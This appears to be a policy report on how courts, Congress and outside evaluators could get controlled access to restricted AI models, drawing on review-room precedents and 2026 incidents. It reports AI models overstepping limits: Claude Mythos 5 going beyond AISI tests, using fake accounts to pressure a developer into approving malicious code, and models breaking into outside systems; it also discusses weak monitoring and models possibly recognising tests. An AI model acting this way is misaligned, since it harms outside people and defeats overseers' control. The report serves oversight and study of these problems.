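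The newspapers' lawyers said the deletion was accidental but had forced them to redo weeks of work at significant cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. But OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the newspapers should not have been using to store their searches. OpenAI also says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

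The two accounts differ mainly over who was to blame for the deletion and how much it mattered. In both, the newspapers' work was on a machine their opponent could alter, and they had no complete copy elsewhere. Microsoft's 2025 protocol reduces that risk by letting readers take their notes away each day. There is no sign that the court punished anyone for the deletion.

### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

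On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that only a limited group of companies would get Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access that same day, Bloomberg reported two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

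The group got in through a computer system that Anthropic reserved for outside vendors, partly by using one member's access as a contractor's employee. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* explains that Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity tasks.

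Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In late April, the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities, according to VKTR. Anthropic does not appear to have published its final findings, any changes it made as a result or any penalty for those involved. Its later rules for customers, such as background checks and managed devices, may partly be a response to the episode, but the company has not said so.

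David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because about 40 companies had access, which he took to mean thousands of people. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for the claim about China, which is a guess. Giving more people access does generally make a leak more likely, but this group came in through a vendor, so a shorter list of customers would not have kept them out.

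The breach soon became part of the debate about who else should have access to the model. White House officials opposed a plan to add about 70 organizations, citing possible misuse and a shortage of computing capacity, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. In a May letter that mentioned the unauthorized access, members of the U.S. House of Representatives called for clear and consistent criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access. Anthropic had nevertheless added about 150 organizations by June.

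### Which controls address which failure?

| Failure | Controls that help | Why they may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A vetted person betrays trust | Background checks, need-to-know limits, logs of who opened each file, penalties, a lawful way to seek disclosure | Wolfe had held his post for three decades; Egilman had signed the order |
| A careless process leaks or loses material | A second check before anything leaves, short distribution lists, immediate notice of errors, separate backups | People under pressure skip checks, and some hide mistakes |
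| An outsider gets in | Strong logins, managed devices, the same rules for contractors as for customers, alerts about unusual use, quick closure of accounts | An outsider using a real account can look like an approved user |

Some cases fit more than one row. The Mythos group were outsiders, but they relied partly on someone's legitimate access. The Samsung leak began as a mistake and became more serious when lawyers who knew about it stayed silent.

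Background checks get most of the attention in arguments about clearing more congressional aides, but they don't prevent a tired associate from making a redaction mistake. Limits on copying would have helped more in two of these cases. If Egilman had been allowed to read Lilly's documents only in a secure review room, he could have described them to a reporter but could not have sent out thousands of pages. If Samsung's employees had needed to visit such a room to read the Teece report, far fewer than 200 would have seen it.

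The vendor route into Mythos suggests that even if a legislature's or court's own staff followed every rule for using a less-restricted model, a contractor that manages their computers could leave an account open. Any access agreement would need to cover the contractor as well.

### Why nobody can calculate a breach rate

There appears to be no reliable count comparing leaks from Congress with leaks from the executive branch. Many officials and aides may have read the same report before it reaches the press, and investigators often fail to identify the source. Prosecutions are a poor substitute, since a count of convictions for leaking classified information would leave out Wolfe, who was convicted of lying.

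For every system described here, the known breaches are only the ones that somebody noticed and disclosed. Apple might never have learned about the Teece report if Ahn had kept quiet in one meeting, and the public learned about the Mythos group because someone talked to Bloomberg. Better detection can also make an institution look less safe. If two institutions each have 20 breaches, and one discovers ten while the other discovers two, the first appears five times worse.

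Nobody has a good figure for the number of opportunities to break the rules either. In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had active clearances, but dividing one convicted aide by that number, which gives about 0.16%, doesn't produce a reliable breach rate. The aide was convicted of lying and had served since 1987, while the 637 covers only people with clearances in a single month. The calculation also leaves out how many files they read and how many leaks went undiscovered.

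A useful breach rate would require a defined group of readers, a count of what they opened, mandatory reporting of every error, and random checks for unreported breaches. The Senate could start by measuring the rate among the personal aides it has allowed to see sensitive compartmented information since 2021.

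## What changes when the protected thing is a capability and not a document?

A confidential document is written before anyone reviews it and is the same for every reader, whereas a less-restricted AI model produces new material for each user, can act on other people's computers, and stays under the developer's control while investigators examine it. Checks on who gets access work about as well for a model as for a document, but limits on copying protect much less. Investigators also need things that a reading room doesn't have to supply, such as a frozen version of the model and money for queries.

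### A user can do more harm than a reader

When David Egilman leaked Eli Lilly's documents, Lilly knew what was in them and could estimate the damage. A person with a less-restricted model can ask it for a way into a hospital's network that nobody has ever written down. The developer cannot list in advance what the user might take away, so it cannot remove the dangerous parts the way a lawyer redacts a license fee from a document.

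The model can also cause trouble its user never wanted. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

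The testers were experts with permission to be there, and none of them leaked anything, so better background checks would have made no difference. Disconnecting the network would have helped, and AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In a document room, cutting the connection stops readers from sending files out. In a room with a model, it also stops the model from reaching anyone else's systems. But investigators then cannot see how the model behaves online, which may be what they most want to know.

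Isolation also works only if someone sets it up correctly. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests by one of its partners. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Even a sealed room can't stop a user from memorizing a short piece of attack code and typing it out at home.

### The developer can change what the investigator is testing

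A model on a developer's servers, unlike a memo a company has handed over, can change overnight. The developer can update it, add a filter, slow it down or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

Some changes are hard to see from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 Sol model that month, the company said a larger model would review higher-risk conversations and could withhold an answer. An investigator who gets no answer from such a system cannot easily tell whether the model was unable to do the task or the reviewing model withheld the answer.

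An investigator reporting a finding about a model therefore has to record not only what the model said but also the exact version, any standing instructions from the developer, the filters in force, the tools the model could use and the settings. The developer has to keep that version available until someone else has checked the result.

Even with all of that fixed, the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and picks one partly at random. A different choice early in a long task can lead to a very different result. Saving the random settings helps, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change the output.

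So investigators should usually report how often a behavior occurs. If it occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Mythos went out of bounds in about 21% of AISI's runs. At that rate, a tester who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing the behavior, and would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs.

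The formula also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, an assumption no one needs to make about a contract, whose text stays the same when an expert examines it. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reported that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognized the test.

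### The $15,000 cap

Thousands of runs cost money, and the closest legal precedent is a dispute over who pays for them. In 2024 the newspapers suing OpenAI wanted an expert to query its models to see whether they would reproduce news articles. OpenAI proposed a secure, isolated environment, much like those in which lawyers inspect source code, and the newspapers could easily have accepted that. But OpenAI also wanted to cap the queries at $15,000 and charge the newspapers half the retail price beyond that, according to HackSignal's *OpenAI's $15,000 Model Inspection Cap Sparks Legal Battle with New York Times*.

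The Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth of queries. If that estimate was right, the allowance covered less than 2% of them, and the newspapers would have owed $392,500 for the rest. Unlike the Times, many plaintiffs could not have paid that, and Best of AI, summarizing the dispute, warned that such prices might deter them from suing.

OpenAI was reasonably concerned that an opponent with unlimited free queries would have no reason to be careful with the computing power they use. But a retail price normally includes a profit, and American courts usually presume that whoever produces evidence pays for producing it. A larger free allowance, with further queries charged at the actual cost of computing, would have met the concern without making the lawsuit a source of revenue.

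The cap also affected what the newspapers could prove. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts, and had said the copied articles in the complaint took "tens of thousands of attempts" to generate. In effect, OpenAI argued that copying was very rare in normal use. Testing that claim takes a very large number of normal prompts, and a tight cap would have left the newspapers with too few.

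Public reports don't make clear how the parties or the judge settled the cap. The later rulings that attracted attention dealt with ChatGPT's stored conversations, which are much more like ordinary documents because an expert can read them without anyone paying for new answers. But they show only the model's answers to past users, so an expert who wants to know how it would respond to a new request still has to run it.

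OpenAI said it used 700,000 GPU hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, to attack its own systems before the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, according to Fortune. If an hour cost $2, the total would be $1.4 million. An overseer does not need to match this, but one with $15,000, about a hundredth of that amount, will miss rare failures that the developer may already know about.

### Prompts as a record of the inquiry

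Prompts usually reveal more about an inquiry than searches in a reading room do, because the investigator has to describe the task. Suppose a committee suspects that a model will help a contractor hide payments from auditors. To test this, someone has to describe the payments to the model, and the follow-up prompts show which answers made the committee more suspicious. A developer that read the prompts in order could prepare its witnesses well.

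Developers have a better reason to read prompts than the Justice Department had to log Representative Jayapal's searches. She could only read files that already existed, but someone with a less-restricted model could ask it for help with a weapon. A list of names and times cannot show whether that happened, and hiding the prompts from the developer would remove one of the few ways to find out. Automated checks that run outside the developer's systems and report only serious alerts would be a reasonable compromise, provided the company under investigation doesn't choose what counts as an alert.

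Investigators also need to keep the prompts and answers as evidence. Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows why. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, it noticed a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

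Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it had kept those transcripts for longer than 30 days, the default retention period for customers' Mythos traffic. A court or committee would want to keep its own transcripts where the developer cannot alter them, at least until any appeal or final report.

### What government testers get

The executive branch already has some of the access an overseer would want. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving both CAISI and the British institute several versions of a system, from fully protected to unprotected. It also shared internal documents and the scores its classifiers gave to particular requests. By comparing versions, a tester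 can measure separately what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards stop.

The conditions attached to this access are less clear. In the Mythos test, AISI ran the model without the usual cyber safeguards and decided whether to connect it to the internet. Anthropic later analyzed the transcripts, and AISI and Anthropic published separate reports. CAISI's detailed terms do not appear to be public, so Congress cannot simply copy them.

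The NSA may have more influence than either institute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". A committee checking how the agency uses this influence would first have to learn which models were involved.

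Researchers call this method structured access, after a 2022 paper in which Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep a model on their own computers and control how each outsider interacts with it. This suits dangerous models because a developer can close a user's account but cannot retrieve a stolen copy. However, the user may see only the model's answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send queries may miss failures or misunderstand their causes. They wanted auditors to be able to study a model's internal calculations, retrain it, and read documents about how the company built and tested it.

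Some evaluators now get part of this access. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models, including their raw reasoning (the text a model generates while working toward an answer). METR published the results in 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### What METR could see and the public could not

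In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its own models. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

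METR's reviewers had read the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is good evidence that overseers need to see withheld material. METR relied only on the internal report, an ordinary document, and ran no model for this review, so a clearance or a protective order could have covered the same access. For some questions, an overseer should request documents before requesting access to the model.

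The terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

METR's next project was much deeper, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. Anthropic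 also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR did have one useful protection. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew where they were doing so. The newspapers' lawyers in the OpenAI case can ask a judge to unseal a document, but METR has no judge to ask. It also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticized redactions.

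Anthropic offered better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Six METR staff members get company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's position is somewhat weaker than theirs, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

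An evaluator also has to be competent and independent. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also has its own need-to-know rule. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename.

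### When the answer becomes the secret

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use, and the company published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

By December, Anthropic had become more secretive. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.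 They had also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken this encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. Some outsiders know more than the public does. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but that he could not yet share all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

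The older systems start when the owner of a secret labels it. Here there was no secret document to label until the models had done the work. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent, because American law can treat information about their design as classified from the moment anyone creates it. No similarly broad rule covers mathematics. An overseer's expert who found such a weakness during a test might therefore hold very dangerous information that was neither classified nor mentioned in a court order. The access agreement would need to specify in advance who must be told, who may keep a copy, and whether the expert may still report that the model could find the weakness.

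Once someone writes the weakness down, the old controls work fairly well again. A committee could send a cleared mathematician to read the proof in a secure room and judge whether the public really faces no immediate threat. Reading the proof would not show how easily another user could get the same result, so the committee would need the model to test that. Such a test may become harder to arrange because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop these attacks.

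### Which of the old controls still work?

| Control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks and clearances | Carry over | A dishonest user is at least as dangerous as a dishonest reader |
| Conflict-of-interest checks on experts | Carry over | Experts may still have worked for the developer or a rival, or want to |
| A judge who can punish breaches | Carries over | Both the developer and the user have promises to keep |
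| Need to know | Needs change | Approval has to name tasks and capabilities, since there is no list of files |
| Confidentiality labels and undertakings | Need change | They must cover dangerous material that does not exist when the user signs |
| Secure review room | Needs change | It must keep the model from acting on outside systems and hold its version fixed |
| Limits on copying | Need change | Someone has to check new output before it leaves, and a user may remember a short answer |
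| Owner bears the cost of disclosure | Needs change | Each query costs money, so the parties need a budget and a fair price |
| Log of names and times only | Fails | It cannot reveal misuse or prove what the model did |
| Summary in place of the original | Fails for testing | It can report past results but cannot answer a new prompt |
| Return or destruction at the end | Fails | It cannot undo actions on outside systems, and destroying transcripts removes the proof |

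## What could a legislature borrow?

In August 2026 a group of House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release the logs of incidents in which their models had broken into other companies' systems. Both companies answered some of the group's questions, but neither released the logs. A committee that wanted to check the answers itself could borrow most of its rules from protective orders and review rooms. But it would have to find a substitute for the judge who oversees a protective order, and under current law it would probably need the developer's consent to use a model.

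### What the members asked for

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own records and, on July 30, disclosed three break-ins. Congress's first step was mild, a request to OpenAI for a briefing, made on August 3 by the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The next day State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant records, because the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws that they enforce.

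On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic seeking logs, the step-by-step records of what the companies' models did. The OpenAI letter had 29 signatures and the Anthropic letter had 22, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released the Anthropic letter, which has 17 questions. The members asked for the models' task prompts and reasoning, and whether the models were "helpful-only", meaning without the usual training to refuse. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. The same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings at which the companies' chief executives would testify under oath.

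Anthropic replied by the August 24 deadline and OpenAI a week later. OpenAI referred Casar to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports, including one by METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. It also said it was building automated shutdown procedures. For now, staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they pause the activity if they cannot, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

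Casar (2026) objected in a second letter to OpenAI, on September 2, that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. The investigators could study only the period from June 26 to July 13 and did not see all of the models' output. They therefore could not examine the message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

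Anthropic had told Casar that the safeguards on its production models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In a separate reply, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He also asked whether the company could now affirm there had been only three incidents. Anthropic's first search had in fact missed a fourth.

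Casar was right about the incidents but slightly overstated the point about safeguards. The American and British government testers have both had access to versions of Anthropic's systems with and without safeguards, so they could have checked part of the claim. Neither appears to have published such a check.

Casar also made refusal easier by asking for *public* release, since the log of a real break-in may show how the attack worked and what the victim had stored. Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse a committee that promised to read the logs in private. The letter to Anthropic also contained no request to preserve anything, though the attorneys general had made such a request to OpenAI. A committee should use its first letter to ask the developer to keep the logs and the exact version of each model involved, since either could be lost while the two sides argue.

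Senators of both parties soon made similar complaints. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for internal communications by October 1, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He argued that the outside investigators could see too little of what led to the attack and what followed it. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026).

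### Would a briefing do?

A committee could use documents and sworn testimony to answer nearly all of the 17 questions to Anthropic, without access to a less-restricted model. The questions concern dates, warnings, monitoring and who told whom, including when a company first called its victims.

A supervised demonstration could be a little more useful if the committee's staff chose the tasks and revealed them on the day. The developer's engineers would type, so no aide would need an account. But staff could watch only a handful of runs, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of 50 would probably not misbehave in any of them. It would make sense for the committee to review logs first, then watch a demonstration, and seek accounts only if an important claim is still in dispute. Anthropic's claim about its production safeguards could well be one, because logs record only what happened and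 the claim is about what *would* have happened.

### A committee tests the claim

Suppose the House Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, decides to test it and Anthropic agrees to cooperate.

The committee first has to establish which safeguards Anthropic means. Fable's classifiers are supposed to block hacking tasks, so they might have stopped these exercises at the first prompt. The claim would then be true, but the committee would learn little about whether the safeguards can stop a model that starts misbehaving halfway through permitted work. The committee should repeat the three original tasks with no safeguards, with the looser settings for approved cyber users, and with the public settings.

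The test would need about five testers. The chair could name three and the senior minority member two, so that the minority would not depend on the chair for a place on the team. Since nothing in the test is classified, the executive branch would not have to clear the testers, and the House's limits on cleared aides would not apply. The House's own security office could arrange background checks. Anthropic would receive the names and have ten days to object to a tester over a specific conflict of interest, such as a pending job offer from a rival. If Anthropic did not object in time, the tester could start, as under the protective order in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI.

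A committee has no judge to rule on such objections, so its two leaders and the company could agree in advance on a referee, perhaps a retired judge. The referee could not hold anyone in contempt, and the main sanction would be a public statement that one side had broken the agreement. That statement would be much weaker than a court order, but it would embarrass either the company or the committee.

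Members of Congress pose a different problem because they are exempt from security clearances and nobody vets them. That exemption does not entitle them to log in to Mythos. The easiest solution is to give no member an account but let members help choose the questions, watch the tests and read the results.

The written scope would replace the "need to know" test. It would list the three tasks and the settings, and it would limit measurement to how often the model tries to reach a system outside the exercise. It would exclude biology and any real target. A tester who wanted to follow up an odd result could ask the referee to extend the scope.

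A narrow scope also addresses much of the worry about trade secrets. The testers need to know whether a safeguard stopped the model, but not how Anthropic built the classifier. Anthropic could redact anything else they came across, within the narrow categories it accepted from METR in October. It has good reason to insist on this, because a member who learned a trade secret could not be sued for reading it aloud on the House floor.

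The model would stay on Anthropic's servers, and its version would stay fixed during the test. The practice targets would run on separate machines with no route to the internet. Before the test, an engineer who works for neither side should try to get out of that network, because a misconfiguration caused the original incidents. The testers would work in a room on Capitol grounds, as lawmakers wanted for the Epstein files.

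The House security office would keep the prompts and answers. Anthropic would run automated checks for serious misuse inside the House's system, as it plans to do for some customers, and see only the alerts and the passages that triggered them. If a tester produced working attack code, the code would stay in the room, and the public report would give only rates and general descriptions. The strictest rules should apply to the code because leaks could still happen, and leaked code could hurt a hospital, which is worse than the embarrassment a leaked failure rate would cause Anthropic.

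Anthropic could suspend a tester immediately after a serious alert. It would have to tell both of the committee's leaders the same day, and the account would reopen after three business days unless the referee agreed with the company. It could not close the other four accounts over one person's mistake. The House security office, rather than the tester's boss, would recommend any punishment. No agreement could prevent the Commerce Department from ordering another shutdown like the one in June, but the committee would keep its transcripts.

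### What it would cost

The figures below are rough. The price of a run is the least certain, because it depends on how long the model works before it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Five people for four months, at $250,000 each a year including benefits and overhead | $417,000 |
| Queries | 3 tasks × 3 settings × 300 runs = 2,700 runs, at $50 each | $135,000 |
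| Practice networks | Machines, setup and the independent check | $75,000 |
| Total | | $627,000 |

At $200 a run, the total would be just over $1 million. The $15,000 allowance that OpenAI proposed in the newspapers' case would buy 300 runs at $50 each, enough for one task under one setting.

Three hundred runs would also provide far fewer than 300 tests of the safeguards, because a safeguard against straying is tested only when the model strays. If that happens in about a fifth of runs, as it did in the British test of Mythos, 300 runs produce about 60 attempts. If the safeguards stopped all 60, the committee could say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about one attempt in 20. That might be enough to support "usually prevents", but "would have prevented" is a stronger claim.

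To save money, the committee could run the original logs, and the transcripts of new runs that went wrong, through Anthropic's classifiers to see which ones they catch. This would cost much less than running the model again. It isn't a perfect substitute, since a model that encounters a classifier early in a run may try something else, but the saving is a good reason to ask for the logs first.

### Who should run the test?

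The committee could ask another body to do the work, either GAO (Congress's audit agency) or an executive-branch tester such as CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing center).

| Host | Skill | Independence | Speed | Minority-party access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Low at first | From the executive, yes; from the chair, no | Fast once the committee has hired people | Whatever the chair or the agreement allows |
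| GAO | Moderate; probably needs to hire model testers | Strong | Slow; its reviews often take many months | Good; it accepts requests from senior minority members |
| CAISI, reporting to Congress | High; it already tests unreleased models | Weak if the executive's own conduct is at issue | Fast, as it already has access | None, unless a law provides it |

CAISI looks best suited to this test because the claim concerns a company and CAISI already knows how to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warned that a testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

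But committees also investigate the executive. If a committee wanted to know whether the Commerce Department was right to restrict Fable and Mythos in June, CAISI would be checking its own department's decision. A president could also tell CAISI to stop helping a committee, and its staff would have little choice but to comply.

Committee staff avoid that problem but bring in party politics. A chair could run hundreds of tests on a company whose executives support the other party, publish the worst transcript and leave out the rest. To make this harder, the agreement should require that both leaders approve the test plan before anyone sees a result, receive all transcripts on the same day, and publish the number of runs alongside any example. Running the same tasks on a rival's model would also show whether a bad result was specific to one company. The minority would still rely on the chair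 to follow the plan, and the next chair might drop it.

GAO is the best permanent host. It works for Congress and serves both parties, and its head has a 15-year term, so no committee chair or president can easily steer its findings. Money can partly fix its weaknesses in skill and speed. A permanent team of eight at the same $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year, excluding queries. That is 2% of the $100 million a year that a draft bill in June would have given CAISI, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Until GAO has such a team, a committee with an urgent question could borrow testers from CAISI, unless the question is about the executive.

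### What if the company refuses?

Casar's letters were requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to answer them. Hawley's letter was also a request, though a chair's letter carries more of a threat.

A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or records, if it has a legitimate legislative purpose. Writing a law on AI safety would easily qualify. A subpoena could reach the logs, the task prompts and the results of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, because all of these are existing records. Trade secrets are not generally exempt. In most House committees the chair can issue a subpoena alone, and the minority cannot issue one. Casar was in the minority in August, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that Democrats take over Congress in January.

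Enforcing a subpoena is slower than issuing one. If a company defied a subpoena, the House could hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. The department might decline to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration has less to fear from a referral than one that has fallen out with it. The House could also sue, which can take years. In theory it could detain the person who refused to comply, but neither chamber has done that since the 1930s.

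No court appears to have decided whether a subpoena can make a company run its model for a committee. House rules cover witnesses, papers and records, and a model's new answer is not a record until someone generates it. The House could argue that model weights are a record because they are a file, but few people would want a copy of Mythos on a committee's computer. It is doubtful that a committee can demand a login, free queries or a frozen version, so it would need the company's consent unless Congress passes a law.

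Consent can be useful for a test, but it is a poor basis for regular oversight. A subpoena gives a company little control over what members do with its documents, whereas an agreement can limit both the scope and the copies, so a chair who is plainly ready to subpoena the logs could probably get decent terms. But in September ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory independent audits.

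Since August, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Next Web noted that it is unsettled whether the duty to report serious incidents covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says the model driving it was internal and never went on the market.

### The 2026 bills

Congress has several bills that would replace consent with a legal duty. All of them give the main powers to the executive.

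| Bill | Who would test | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A new Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing role reported | The homeland security secretary, after an incident |
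| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from 2025 | An Energy Department program | Developers could not release a model before submitting it for testing |

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. Under the bill, evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. That matters for cases like Casar's, which involved tests on both internal and released models. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three newest bills.

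"No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Evaluators working on site at Anthropic could have tested its claim about safeguards within weeks. But they would work for the government, and Congress would learn their findings only if the law or the commerce secretary allowed it.

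Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on private verifiers, which could be more independent of the president than CAISI is but might be less independent of the companies, especially if the companies chose and paid them.

The July version of FRONTIER, since revised, gave Congress and the courts a role. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Congress would receive every emergency order against a model and a report every six months on how the Commerce Department used the power. A developer could challenge an order at a hearing where the secretary had to justify it, and then in the federal courts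 in Washington. The verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, but Congress would have had no such right.

The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in September. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the Energy Department bill, were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called that draft much weaker than FRONTIER.

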